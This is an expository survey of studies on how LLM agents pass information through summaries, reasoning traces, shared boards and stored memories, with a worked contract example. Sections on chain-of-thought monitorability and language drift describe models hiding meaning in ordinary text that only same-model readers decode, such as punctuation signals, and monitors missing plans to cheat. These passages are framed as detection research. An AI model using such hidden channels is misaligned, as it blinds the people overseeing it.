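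The summariser also mattered more than the model that read its summary. On the medical records, using a summariser with 7 billion parameters instead of about 1 billion raised accuracy by 60%, while using an answering model with 405 billion instead of 70 billion raised it by 12%. This fits the data processing inequality, since a better answering model can't recover a diagnosis that the summary left out. The result also suggests that a developer with a limited budget should spend it on the subagents that read the sources before upgrading the lead agent. But the study mostly tested single exchanges between models without reasoning traces, so it is weaker evidence about today's agents.

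### What the estimate misses

The ratio in the formula can't exceed *N*, so the estimate can't exceed log *N*. With 20 patients, the limit is 4.3 bits. Summaries by the largest Qwen and Gemma models reached it, which means only that they were specific enough to identify the patient. Each record is more than 5,000 words long, and a good summary surely reveals more than 4.3 bits about it. If two summarisers both reach the limit, the estimate can't show which is better.

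The amount of information that can be confirmed grows very slowly with the number of documents. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018) proves that, without assumptions about the data, no method can use *N* samples to guarantee with high confidence that the mutual information is above roughly log *N*. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) describes the same limit as a number of samples that has to grow exponentially with the information. Confirming 20 bits this way would take around a million samples, and confirming anything close to the 1,100-bit capacity of a 64-token message is infeasible. The 2018 paper offers a practical alternative, estimating two entropies separately and subtracting one from the other, which gives realistic figures but no guarantee.

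The estimates also depend on which model calculates the probabilities. He and colleagues found that models with 1 to 3 billion parameters could assign high probabilities to nonsense, so they mostly used a separate model with 7 or 8 billion parameters as the scorer. Switching scorers moved all the estimates up or down by a fixed amount. This doesn't affect the trend with size within one model family, but comparisons between families are less reliable because a Qwen model scored the Llama summaries and a Llama model scored the Qwen and Gemma ones. A figure in bits is therefore hard to interpret unless the scorer is named, and figures from different scorers shouldn't be ranked together.

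The estimate doesn't measure whether a summary is true, either. One summary dated a patient's heart disease to October 1995, when the record gave 1989. It could still score well because it also described a kidney transplant biopsy, which would be improbable given most other patients' records. Wrong answers of this kind made up 36% of the summarisers' errors. Across Llama models' summaries of web pages, higher mutual information went with better predictions of the right answer (a correlation of magnitude 0.84), but larger models may simply do better on both measures.

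Longer messages often add little. When He and colleagues asked for summaries of three, six or nine sentences, neither the accuracy nor the estimated information changed much. The estimate alone would be weak evidence because some summaries had already reached its limit, but the accuracy result supports the same conclusion. In a separate test, they let the answering model ask the summariser further questions. A second round added information, but a third added no more.

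Letting the receiving agent ask for what it needs can save many more bits than trimming the message. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, gave one agent a table of yes-or-no entries and another agent the number of the entry it needed. A table with 1,024 entries holds 1,024 bits, but asking for one entry takes 10 bits and the reply takes one. The second agent answered 22 of 25 cases correctly when it received the full table in a compact code, and all 25 when it asked for the entry. With more room to reason, it also got all 25 right from the full table, so the three earlier errors came from misreading a table that had been delivered in full.

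### What another agent adds

With several senders, what matters is how much each adds to what the others have already supplied. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, start from a standard rule for mutual information. If agents produce outputs *Z*₁ to *Z*ₙ about a task *X* with the answer *Y*, then

total information = Σ I(*Z*ᵢ; *Y* | *X*, earlier outputs)

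An agent that repeats an earlier agent's message adds zero to the total, which can't exceed H(*Y* | *X*), the uncertainty about the answer that remains after reading the task.

They define an effective channel as one independent source of information relevant to the task, so two agents that reason in nearly the same way provide only one. Their model adds a rate α, the chance that a new channel uncovers evidence that is still missing. With *K* channels, the share of the uncertainty that remains is then at most

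(1 − α)ᴷ

If α is 0.5, one channel removes at least half of the uncertainty on average, two remove at least three quarters, and three remove at least seven eighths. Adding agents without adding channels does not change these fractions.

Yang and colleagues use a substitute called *K*\* because counting the true channels would require knowing the answers. They convert each agent's output into a vector that represents its meaning, measure how similar every pair of vectors is, and calculate how many distinct directions the vectors cover. For two agents, *K*\* is 2 when their similarity is 0 and 1.22 when it is 0.9.

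The experiments covered groups of 2 to 16 agents on seven benchmarks, using three open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. With majority voting, sixteen identical agents averaged 65.3%, while two agents with different models and personas averaged 67.7%. But the 65.3% is an average over all three models, so a mixed team may have gained partly from including a stronger model.

*K*\* was a rough guide to accuracy. On a set of science questions, it rose from 1.20 for identical agents to 1.52 for the most varied ones, and voting accuracy rose from 81.3% to 87.5%. But giving agents different personas raised *K*\* by 0.15 and accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, whereas using different models raised *K*\* by 0.04 and accuracy by 2.5 points. Personas seem to have changed how the agents wrote more than what they found out. Yang and colleagues note that *K*\* measures differences in meaning,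 which may have nothing to do with the task.

This theory also doesn't easily explain why messages would help on a science exam, where every agent reads the same question. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) proves in *PACE* that if agents have no relevant evidence beyond what they all share, exchanging messages cannot add information about the answer. Extra agents can still help because real models don't extract everything from a question in one attempt. The gains Yang and colleagues measured are therefore better understood as gains in usable information, and communication may not be the best way to obtain it. In results that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalysed from an earlier study, a single attempt averaged 67.0%, a debate among five agents 71.5%, and a simple vote over five independent attempts 74.7%.

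When agents do hold different evidence, judging each contribution separately can be badly misleading. Chu and Shen describe one agent that knows which of two connectors a customer ordered and another that knows which one arrived. If both types are equally likely, each agent correctly reports a 50% chance of a match, and the receiver learns nothing from the two reports together. If the agents state the connector types instead, the receiver knows whether they match. In a fuller version of this task, combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, and passing on the underlying facts gave it in all 60. The dates and the amendment in the contract case are related in the same way, so there is reason to send findings along with verdicts.

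### Information that only some readers can extract

Any extra meaning that a message has for copies of the sender's model can also be measured in bits. Suppose, in the invented example, that training has led copies of A's model to end a verdict with a full stop when they are sure and to leave it out when an amendment is missing. The words are still "the payment was late", but the message now carries 0.8 bits about the answer for B instead of 0.53. Measuring with a scoring model that had learned the same habit would capture the difference, but a reviewer would see four ordinary words and might take a missing full stop for a typing error.

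*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) distinguishes two reasons why a monitor can fall short of an ideal one. It may wrongly predict what the agent will do after writing a given trace (the information gap), or it may fail to recognise the behaviour it is meant to detect even when it predicts the agent's actions correctly (elicitation error). According to the paper, elicitation error is likely to dominate for current models because they have little ability to hide reasoning in ordinary text. A monitor that runs on the agent's own model has no information gap by construction, but for the same reason, its success doesn't show that a person could have understood the trace.

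An investigator can measure usable information separately for each reader. B and a human reviewer would each estimate the probability that a payment was late, with and without A's message, for many contracts. The usable information each reader gets from the messages, in bits, is the average increase in log₂ of the probability that reader gave to the right answer. If B gains much more than the reviewer, the messages may contain something the reviewer can't see, or B may be better at understanding contracts. Repeating the test with messages that people wrote in plain English would help distinguish these explanations.

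## Testing whether the receiving model uses the reasoning

Suppose A sends B its whole trace and B then gives the right answer. B may have followed the reasoning, copied the answer from the last line, or worked it out without help. A measured gain in bits doesn't show which. To find out, a tester has to change what B receives and see how its answers change.

### Setting up the test

The tester picks a sender, a receiver and a set of problems with known answers. The sender solves each problem once, and the tester saves the trace so that every condition uses the same text. The receiver then attempts each problem several times per condition, because its answers vary between attempts.

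| What the receiver gets besides the problem | What the result helps to show |
|---|---|
| Nothing | How often the receiver succeeds by itself |
| The sender's answer alone | How much copying could achieve |
| The first tenth of the trace, then the first two tenths, and so on | When the trace becomes useful |
| The trace without any statement of the answer | Whether the reasoning helps by itself |
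| The trace with a wrong answer in place of the right one | Whether the receiver copies or checks |
| A trace of similar length from another problem | Whether any extra text has an effect |

The receiving model, B, needs the same chance to reason in every condition. If B reasons at length when it works alone but must answer at once when it has A's trace, the comparison mixes the effect of having the trace with the effect of reasoning less.

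Removing the answer from a trace is also difficult. A tester could delete "late" from the end of A's trace, but a reader who knows that the deadline was 31 March and that the money came on 2 April can still work out the answer. It is therefore best to try several cut-off points and report the results for each.

Most published tests give the receiver the complete problem, whereas B has never seen the contract. These tests can show whether a model benefits from another's work on a question, but they provide less evidence about handovers in which the sender reports facts that the receiver lacks.

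### Copying, guidance and ability

Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, gave receivers growing portions of a trace. Their senders were two Qwen3 models with 4 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The receivers were four weaker models: Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-0.6B, SmolLM3-3B and a Llama model with 8 billion parameters that DeepSeek had trained on traces from its R1 model. This made twelve pairs for each of three benchmarks:

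- AIME: competition maths problems with a whole number as the answer.
- MMLU-Pro: knowledge questions with ten options.
- ZebraLogic: puzzles in which the solver uses clues to fill in a grid, such as who lives in which house.

They split each trace into ten parts of similar length and showed the receiver the problem with none of the parts, the first part, the first two, and so on. They either marked the reasoning as finished, so the receiver had to answer at once, or left it open, so the receiver could reason further before answering. They took the majority answer from five attempts as the receiver's answer.

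| | AIME | MMLU-Pro | ZebraLogic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senders' own accuracy | 70–84% | 76–83% | 80–96% |
| Receivers' own accuracy | 16–46% | 41–63% | 8–62% |
| Average gap to the sender after reading the full trace | 0.2 points | 0.5 points | 3.6 points |
| First correct answers that came before the trace stated the full answer, when answering at once | 5.5% | 64.4% | 40.1% |
| The same, when free to go on reasoning | 88.1% | not reported | 77.1% |

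With a full trace, the receivers did almost as well as the senders on all three benchmarks. The results for partial traces suggest that they did so for different reasons.

Copying explains most of the AIME results when receivers had to answer immediately. In 94.5% of cases, a receiver first got the answer right only after the trace had stated it. The four receivers differ widely in ability, yet they improved almost in step as they saw more of the trace, as we would expect if they were all copying the answer from it.

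When receivers could keep reasoning, the trace seems to have guided them. Most of their first correct answers on AIME came before the trace stated the answer, but some of these were to problems they could have solved alone. Cheng and colleagues therefore looked at 494 cases in which the receiver had failed without a trace and succeeded before the answer appeared. In 235 of them, the partial trace mainly offered an approach, such as a useful way to set up the equations. In 234, it already contained concrete intermediate results, and the other 25 were unclear. A language model assigned these labels, and the researchers agreed with 42 of the 50 they checked.

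The receiver's own ability mattered most on MMLU-Pro. The receivers' scores differed before they read any of the trace, and their ranking stayed much the same until close to the end. If a receiver already knows the relevant fact, a correct answer after reading 30% of the trace is weak evidence that the reasoning in that portion helped.

Checking only whether a trace states the complete answer can be misleading, as the ZebraLogic results show. Receivers that had to answer at once often succeeded before the trace stated the complete solution, but by then it had given them 82.8% of the grid on average, so they were mostly repeating what the sender had already worked out. Receivers that could go on reasoning needed only 37.7% of the grid and did much of the puzzle themselves.

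These figures have two weaknesses. A receiver got a new chance to answer with each portion, so some of its first correct answers were probably lucky. On AIME, the researchers also treated the answer as stated once the right number appeared anywhere in the trace, even as an unrelated intermediate value. This would exaggerate copying and understate guidance. Cheng and colleagues tracked when the answer appeared but didn't remove it, so their evidence for copying is a close match in timing, not a direct test.

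### Stopping the sender early

If receivers can often answer from part of a trace, the sender may not need to finish it. But in real use, nobody knows the right answer, so nobody can tell when the trace is sufficient. Cheng and colleagues tried using agreement instead, stopping the sender when a group of receivers all gave the same answer.

Stopping the first time receivers agreed was unreliable. On AIME, when receivers had to answer immediately, stopping as soon as two agreed used 51% of the sender's trace but lowered accuracy by 27 percentage points. Requiring four receivers to agree on the same answer for two consecutive portions of the trace used 82% of it, and accuracy was 1.5 points higher than the sender's own. When receivers could reason before answering, the stricter rule used 74% of the trace and lowered accuracy by 0.7 points.

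The stricter rule, which requires agreement to last for two portions, probably works on AIME because it tends to be met only after the sender has written the answer. When four receivers had to answer at once, 92% of agreements that lasted for two portions came after the sender had written the answer, compared with 67% of single agreements.

The saving may be smaller than it looks, because Cheng and colleagues simulated the rule on finished traces and counted only the sender's tokens. A real system would also have to run four receivers repeatedly. Some of the token figures for MMLU-Pro must also be wrong, since they show the stricter rule stopping sooner than the looser one. Receivers can also agree on a wrong answer, especially if the sender has just written it down.

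### Planting errors

A tester can check for copying directly by putting a wrong answer in the trace and seeing whether the model repeats it. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, changed a number in the last sentence of traces for school maths problems, then gave each altered trace back to the model that wrote it and had the model answer from it. On English problems, a DeepSeek-R1 model with 7 billion parameters gave the planted number 56% of the time, while the version with 32 billion did so 12% of the time. On Swahili problems, the larger model's rate rose to 60%. How much copying occurs therefore depends on the model reading the trace and the language, as well as on the trace itself.

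For most of the DeepSeek-R1 models, the wrong number hurt performance more than deleting the last third of the trace. A model can often complete the work when the ending is missing, but it tends to use a plausible number if the trace already contains one. Deleting the answer and replacing it therefore test different things, and a thorough test includes both.

Traces that are already wrong provide another control. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) ranked 12 models by how well weaker models could use their traces. These readers were more likely to recover from a wrong trace if it came from a model whose correct traces were also helpful. The ranking by helpfulness of correct traces and the ranking by recovery from wrong ones had correlations of 0.62 to 0.84, depending on the reader. If the most helpful traces had only made the answer easier to copy, they should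 have done the most harm when they were wrong. The result therefore counts against copying as the main difference between senders, but wrong traces still misled readers, so it doesn't show that readers never copied.

### Altering the reasoning itself

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, made seven kinds of change to traces partway through. Two kept the meaning: a paraphrase of everything so far, and a correct step by another model. Two added noise, in the form of random characters or a paragraph from Wikipedia. The other three inserted a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, or the start of reasoning about another topic. Nine open-weight models then continued their own altered traces, eight times each, on 600 maths problems and smaller sets of science and logic problems.

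The models usually still reached the right answer, and larger ones recovered more reliably. They often wrote something like "Wait, that's not right" and went back to the problem. This makes an unchanged answer hard to interpret, because it could come from a model that ignored its trace or from one that read the trace closely enough to reject the error. The length of the later reasoning can help distinguish the two. The Wikipedia paragraph made traces more than 50% longer in every model, so the models were reacting to it even when their answers stayed the same.

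The paraphrase caused the most consistent drop in accuracy, although it was meant to preserve the meaning. About 15% of sentences in ordinary traces expressed doubt about the preceding reasoning, compared with 7% in the paraphrased parts and 8% in what the models wrote next. Von Recum and colleagues conclude that expressions of doubt help models correct themselves. That may be only part of the explanation, because adding "Wait" after a paraphrase recovered at most 3 percentage points of accuracy on the logic problems, and a judging model found that 2% to 8% of the paraphrases weren't equivalent to the originals.

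This still matters for handovers, because summarizing a trace also tidies its style. If A's summary keeps every date but drops the places where A stopped to recheck, B may be less likely to recheck anything.

In a smaller test, a different model took over after the change, 30% of the way through the reasoning. QwQ-32B got most of its attempts right on 97% of problems when it continued the traces of a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The small model did so on 67% of problems with QwQ-32B's traces and 65% with its own. The receiver's ability evidently mattered far more than the sender's. But every model in the study had already solved all the problems, and most of the reasoning remained, so a good trace could not help much.

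### Moving traces between languages

Zhao and colleagues also had a model reason about the same maths problems in 11 languages, then gave it questions in one language with the traces it had written in another. A DeepSeek-R1 model with 14 billion parameters scored 87% on Telugu questions with its Chinese traces, compared with less than 30% with its Telugu ones. On Chinese questions, Telugu traces cut its accuracy from almost 90% to 40%.

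Most of this gap probably arises because the model reasons badly in Telugu. But the language of the traces also matters. When the researchers machine-translated Swahili and Telugu traces into English, the model usually did better with the translations than with the originals. The language of the question mattered too. With the same Swahili traces, the model got 33% of the English questions right but only 26% of the Swahili ones.

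These results show that a model can fail to use sound reasoning because of the language it is written in. They don't measure how well reasoning passes between different models, because the same model wrote and read every trace.

### Model families and compression

*CoT-X* (2025) tested more combinations of models. It used four DeepSeek-R1 models and four Qwen3 models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, each as both sender and receiver. This gave 64 pairs, including each model paired with itself. The task was to answer 7,501 multiple-choice questions from Japanese medical licensing exams.

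Reasoning transferred best between models in the same family. Across families, Qwen3 models did better with DeepSeek-R1 traces than DeepSeek-R1 models did with Qwen3 traces. The paper's explanation for the better transfer within families is that those models write and read reasoning in more compatible ways.

The asymmetry may simply reflect that the Qwen3 models knew more medicine. They were much better at these exams, and the one with 8 billion parameters beat the DeepSeek-R1 model with 7 billion by more than 40 percentage points when each used its own reasoning. Separating the two explanations would require each receiver's score without any trace, which the paper's baselines don't include. The families are also related, since DeepSeek built its R1 models of these sizes on Qwen2.5, so the matrix provides little evidence about transfer between unrelated models.

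The paper mainly proposes compressing traces before passing them on. Qwen3-32B divided each trace into segments, scored them for importance and rewrote the best ones to fit a token limit. With a limit of 64 tokens, receivers averaged 52% using these summaries and 37% using the first 64 tokens of the trace. The difference shrank as the limit rose to 1,024 tokens. It was largest for small receivers and when the sender and receiver came from different model families, perhaps because the rewriting removed the sender's peculiarities.

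Part of this gain could come from the receiving model copying the answer. A 64-token summary kept the conclusion and the main evidence, whereas the first 64 tokens of a long trace rarely reach an answer. Sending only the chosen option would have helped test this. The summariser, Qwen3-32B, may also have added its own knowledge, since it scored 80% on these exams by itself.

### Transfer as a warning sign

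Training could gradually give words in a model's traces meanings that other readers don't know. Developers could watch for this by checking whether unrelated models can still use the traces. If the model keeps benefiting from its own traces while other models benefit less and less, the traces may be drifting from ordinary language.

A fair check has to allow for some models being better readers than others. Suppose, with invented figures, that A's model answers 80% of problems correctly with A's traces and B's model answers 74%. With B's traces, the scores are 72% and 66%. A's model leads by 6 points either way, so it is simply the better reader. If B's model later falls to 60% with A's traces and nothing else changes, the lead on those traces grows to 20 points:

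excess advantage = (80 − 60) − (72 − 66) = 14 points

A single positive result isn't alarming, because the family advantage in *CoT-X* would produce one without any hidden meaning. The trend during training is more informative, particularly if the readers stay the same and include an earlier version of A's model, which shares A's background but not any habits A picked up later.

*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) uses a test that can be used to check whether a model uses the reasoning it receives. RLVR is training that rewards answers a program can check. In the test, a model reads a reasoning trace for a maths problem, cut off before the answer, and has to predict the answer without seeing the problem. Both the model that wrote the trace and other models take the test. Hiding the problem prevents a capable model from solving it from scratch, though the model can still finish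 a nearly complete calculation.

Good transfer wouldn't show that people understand the traces. Models learn from much of the same text, and increasingly from one another's output, so they may share a shorthand that people can't follow. The receiving model may also succeed by copying or through its own ability. A test based on final answers would miss anything in the trace that the receiving model doesn't need for the task, such as a plan to cheat. In *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) found that one model's explanation often leads other models to behave in the same way, but they urge caution about drawing new insights from such explanations. A trace that helps the receiving model may not be a faithful account of how the first model reached its answer.

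Poor transfer can also have innocent explanations. The receiver may be too weak. In *Capable yet Parsimonious*, Luo, Ren and colleagues (2026) found that weaker models benefited less from very compact traces and sometimes answered wrongly even when the trace stated the right answer. The trace's language or style may also not suit the receiver. Or the receiver may understand the trace but give its answer in the wrong format, which Cheng and colleagues suspect happened in some of their logic puzzles.

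A developer who sees transfer falling should therefore try stronger reader models from several families, check the format of their answers, and ask people to explain individual steps of the trace. Drift is the more likely explanation if capable models from other families fail on traces that a fresh copy of the sender's model can still use, and people can't follow those traces either.

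## Storing and combining reasoning from several agents

In the tests so far, the model that received a trace worked on the same problem as the model that wrote it. Agents could save more work through compositional reuse, in which reasoning written for one task becomes part of another agent's solution to a different task. Suppose A has found that the supply contract counts the payment period from the printed invoice date. An agent that schedules next year's payments could use this finding without exchanging a message with A or learning whether the March payment was late.

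### From a finished run to a reusable piece

Getting a piece of reasoning from one task to another takes seven steps, and the designer of the system has a choice at each:

1. Select what to keep. A system can learn from successful runs only, or from failures too.
2. Shorten it. General wording fits more tasks but gives less guidance on each.
3. Label it with the conditions under which it holds, or leave later readers to guess them.
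4. Store it, by adding it to a growing list or by merging it with earlier entries.
5. Retrieve it, by matching the wording or topic of the new task or by letting the agent choose.
6. Check it against the facts of the new task, or trust it.
7. Combine it with other pieces, or just place them side by side in the context.

Shortening a lesson for storage often removes details needed to label when it applies. *Memory as Belief* (2026) prompts the model that extracts lessons to generalise them by removing one-off entities and numbers. This makes a lesson easier to reuse, but a date or a name may be the only clue to when it applies. *Mem²Evolve* (2026) addresses this by giving each stored item a separate field for the cases it suits.

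Merging can also remove details. *Use and Disuse* (2026) follows two memories from ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, as a model repeatedly rewrites them. A record of moving a remote control first included its destination, then shrank to one item in a list of completed tasks, and finally lost its details. A general lesson about using a desk lamp survived and gained support from later episodes. This is a good result unless someone later needs the lost details, such as where the remote control went.

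### Conversations, boards and memories

The simplest design passes the whole conversation to the next agent. This loses nothing, but every agent has to find the useful parts itself, and the context fills up as the work goes on.

A shared board avoids this. *AISAC* (Bhattacharya and Som, 2025) describes a research assistant built at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, whose agents can write to named slots in a database. One slot might hold the payment deadline and another a draft of the report. Agents can read, search, extend or correct a slot without reading the conversation behind it. The system records who wrote each entry and when, and logs every action separately.

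The design deliberately revives the one used in Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding program from the 1970s in which specialist modules posted guesses about sounds, words and phrases to a common "blackboard" and built on one another's guesses. Bhattacharya and Som argue that chat between agents has largely replaced this pattern in systems based on language models, and that chat histories grow ever longer as a result. Scientists at Argonne already use AISAC, but its developers have not yet reported an end-to-end evaluation, so its advantage over chat has not been demonstrated.

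Agents can reuse lessons distilled from earlier tasks. In *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a language model judges whether each run succeeded and then extracts up to three lessons from it. Each lesson has a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of content. For each new task, the system finds the most similar past task and adds its lessons to the agent's instructions. In one case, an agent had to find the date of a customer's first purchase. Without memory, it looked only at recent orders and gave the latest date, but when given a lesson from an earlier task, it opened the full order history and found the right one.

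On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on realistic websites, ReasoningBank raised success rates by 4.6 to 8.3 percentage points across three models and did better than a system that reused raw past runs. Its agents used only about 4% more tokens per task than agents without memory, because shorter runs offset part of the extra tokens used to judge runs and extract lessons from them.

*Metacognitive Reuse* (Didolkar, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar idea to mathematics. A model solves a problem, criticises its own solution and writes down "behaviours", each a name with a short instruction. One behaviour is a reminder to subtract the overlap when adding the probabilities of two events. The model built a handbook of 1,457 behaviours from 60 past AIME competition problems, and the system supplied 40 of them with each new problem. On the maths benchmarks, models used up to 46% fewer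 reasoning tokens with similar or better accuracy. This figure excludes the tokens used to build the handbook, for which the model wrote 16 traces per problem, and the behaviours also make the input longer.

In another test, a model retried a problem using behaviours taken from its own earlier attempts. Its accuracy was up to 10% higher than when it criticised and revised its first attempt, though it wrote more tokens. Part of the gain may come from the extra attempts, because the behaviours were drawn from 16 attempts and the revising model saw only one. Didolkar and colleagues also trained models on traces written with the handbook, so the models don't need the handbook when they are used.

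### What the 2026 studies changed

Lessons from one model don't always help another. In *MemCollab*, Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on four maths and programming benchmarks. It averaged 57.1% without memory, 59.8% with lessons from its own runs, and 55.0% with lessons from a model with 32 billion parameters. The larger model's lessons raised scores slightly on two benchmarks but lowered the score on a third by almost nine points.

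Their solution is to compare two models' traces for the same problem, one of them preferably correct, and store lessons about what to do and what to avoid. They label each entry with the problem type and the two models. With these entries, the small model averaged 71.6%. It reached 67.5% with lessons from comparing only its own attempts, so most of the improvement seems to come from comparing attempts rather than from using a second model.

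*Hippo* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also compares several attempts at each task. It learns only when at least one attempt failed or succeeded for the wrong reasons. It then checks the new lesson against related ones, discards duplicates, and resolves conflicts by stating when each piece of advice applies. The method requires several attempts at every task, but with GPT-5.6 Sol it raised success on WebArena from 64.2% to 72.9%, and on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified from 81.5% to 88.5%.

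In the same tests, ReasoningBank gained only 0.2 points on WebArena with GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.8 to 1.5 points with three other models. Allowing an agent without memory to take 50 steps instead of 30 helped more with all four models. Stronger models may have less to learn from stored lessons, but that can't fully explain the small gains, since Claude Haiku 4.5 gained just 0.8 points even though it completed only 33.8% of the tasks without memory.

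Some of the benefit may not depend on the lessons' content. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered agents' memories and measured how performance changed. Removing ReasoningBank's lessons lowered success on WebArena, but replacing their text with strings of symbols made little difference. Emptying or swapping raw records of past runs, however, caused large drops on most tasks. The pattern was similar in G-Memory, a memory system for teams of agents. Zhao and colleagues attribute the small effect of changing the lessons to their vagueness, models' tendency to favor information from the current task, and benchmarks that models can often solve with their existing knowledge.

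*Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) seems to contradict this. Its agents averaged 74.4% on four reasoning and planning tasks when given distilled strategies, compared with 60.6% when given past runs word for word and 51.8% with no memory. Both results could be right, since a higher score doesn't show that the agent followed the lesson, and some lessons are more specific than others. A cautious designer can store both past runs and distilled lessons. In *AgentSpec* (2026), the memory that worked best across reasoning methods stored raw runs, summaries and general insights together.

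These systems provide much stronger evidence for reusing reasoning than for combining it. ReasoningBank puts lessons side by side, and Ouyang and colleagues leave composing them into larger strategies to future work. On shopping tasks, the success rate fell from 49.7% with lessons from one past task to 44.4% with lessons from four.

### When dividing a problem pays

When several agents split up one problem, they have to combine their results. Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, worked out mathematically when this is worthwhile. They divide an input of *N* items equally among *w* agents and count three costs:

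- size, the total number of steps by all agents
- depth, the longest chain of steps that must happen one after another, which roughly determines the waiting time
- communication, the number of times an agent sends a message

Depth here includes written steps, unlike opaque serial depth. The three costs constrain one another. A single agent with enough context can imitate any team in about the same total number of steps, so splitting can save time or context but not work. The time saved is also limited, because

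depth ≥ size ÷ *w*

If a task needs only a fixed number of messages no matter how many agents share it, one agent could solve it in a fixed number of steps. So the time a team saves can keep growing only if its agents send more messages.

The paper analyses three families of tasks. The costs below leave out constant factors.

| Task family | Example | Depth | Communication | What splitting saves |
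|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Find one invoice's payment date among *N* records | constant | constant | Context |
| State tracking | Find where five containers are after *N* swaps | *N*/*w* + log *w* | *w* | Context and time |
| *k*-hop reasoning | Find the auditor of the owner of the supplier (*k* = 2) | *k* | *k* | Context |

State tracking benefits most because each agent can combine its share of the container swaps into one overall rearrangement without knowing where the containers started. The agents then merge these rearrangements in pairs, which takes log₂ *w* rounds for *w* agents. With 1,024 swaps, one agent needs about 1,024 steps in a row, while 32 agents need about 32 + 5 = 37. With 1,024 agents, it takes only 11 steps, but the agents send about 1,024 messages.

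In *k*-hop reasoning, each hop depends on the one before, so an agent can't look up the owner's auditor until someone has found the owner. If the facts are spread among agents, every hop may require another message, and adding agents doesn't shorten the chain. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues prove that no method can improve on communication in any of the three families, and that depth can be improved little or not at all.

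Experiments with two Llama models tested the predictions by comparing the best method for each task with a majority vote. For recall, voting did about as well as splitting the list, or better, on lists of 64 to 512 items, but splitting did better on longer ones. For state tracking, models had to determine whether a string of up to 512 digits contained an odd number of ones. Merging partial results in rounds was the most accurate method, especially on long strings. For chains of 4 to 20 hops, looking up one hop at a time generally beat voting, though not always at four hops.

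The mathematics assumes that every agent does its part correctly, and in the experiments ordinary software determined what each agent sent and to whom. The mathematics therefore gives an upper limit on what a team could achieve, and agents that have to work out for themselves what to share may do much worse.

### Agents that each hold part of the facts

Peng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry*, tested pairs of agents in a game where they place objects in four bins. Each agent knows only some of the rules that determine where the objects go. One might know that the bear and the ball belong in the same bin, and the other that the ball and the car belong in the same row. Neither knows which rules its partner has. The researchers trained small models for the game and varied what the agents could say.

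The best results with written reasoning came from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters:

| What agents could do | Games won | Games won with a checker |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteer rules and ask for them | 58.7% | 89.3% |
| Ask, and answer questions | 56.7% | 82.7% |
| Volunteer rules only | 37.0% | 65.3% |
| Neither | 38.3% | 54.3% |

Asking for information worked better than volunteering it, probably because an agent knows what it is missing but has to guess what its partner needs. When agents could only volunteer rules, 79% of the rules they sent were redundant. Agents with different abilities also did badly together. Even with the checker, pairs in which one agent could only volunteer information and the other could only ask or answer won 41% of their games.

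But winning is weak evidence that agents combined what they knew. The same Llama model, trained without written reasoning and unable to communicate, won 84.7% of games without the checker. It won largely by trying placements until one worked, which the game allowed. In the contract case, an agent can't safely find the right penalty by trial and error.

### Two correct results and one wrong conclusion

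Stored reasoning can go wrong even when the original work contains no mistakes, as an invented continuation of the contract case shows. This version leaves out the missing amendment, so the buyer has 30 days from the invoice date.

The system stores a lesson from A's reasoning: "Payment is due 30 days after the printed invoice date." Agent D works on another invoice under the same contract, which the buyer disputed on the twelfth day. D finds a clause that gives the buyer 14 extra days if it disputes an invoice before the original deadline, and correctly extends the deadline. The system shortens D's reasoning to "A dispute adds 14 days to the deadline." This leaves out the condition that the buyer must dispute the invoice before the original deadline, because D's case easily met it.

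Agent E then handles an invoice dated 1 March. The buyer disputed it on 3 April and paid on 10 April. E retrieves both lessons and calculates:

1 March + 30 days = 31 March
31 March + 14 days = 14 April

E concludes that the payment was on time. But the buyer raised the dispute three days after the deadline, so it got no extension and paid ten days late. A and D were both right, and so was E's arithmetic. Asking A and D to recheck their answers would not reveal the problem.

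State tracking avoids this because each partial result applies to any starting position. D's lesson would be equally safe to combine if it included its condition: "If the buyer disputes the invoice before the original deadline, add 14 days." E could then see that the dispute on 3 April came after the 31 March deadline and reject the extension.

### How inherited errors spread

Stored errors can do more harm than errors in a single message because later agents may retrieve them many times. Song and colleagues tested a memory that kept adding lessons from successful and failed runs without merging or removing any. Performance rose at first but eventually fell below that of an agent with no memory. The researchers attribute the decline to flawed lessons that agents retrieved repeatedly, lessons that recorded actions without reasons, and duplicate or conflicting entries. The decline does not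 show how much of the harm came from false lessons and how much from clutter.

Learning only from successful runs wouldn't solve this, because an agent can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. Failed runs can also produce correct lessons. For example, a rule about overlapping probabilities remains true even if the agent that wrote it later made an arithmetic mistake. Didolkar and colleagues built one of their handbooks from traces whether or not their answers were correct, and accuracy held up or improved.

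ReasoningBank's judge labelled 72.7% of runs on shopping tasks correctly. Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges of different accuracy and found that success rates were similar when the judge was 70% to 90% accurate and highest when it was perfect. They conclude that the method tolerates the judge's errors. The experiments by Zhao and colleagues suggest a less reassuring explanation. Agents may pay so little attention to the content of lessons that false ones do little harm and true ones give little help.

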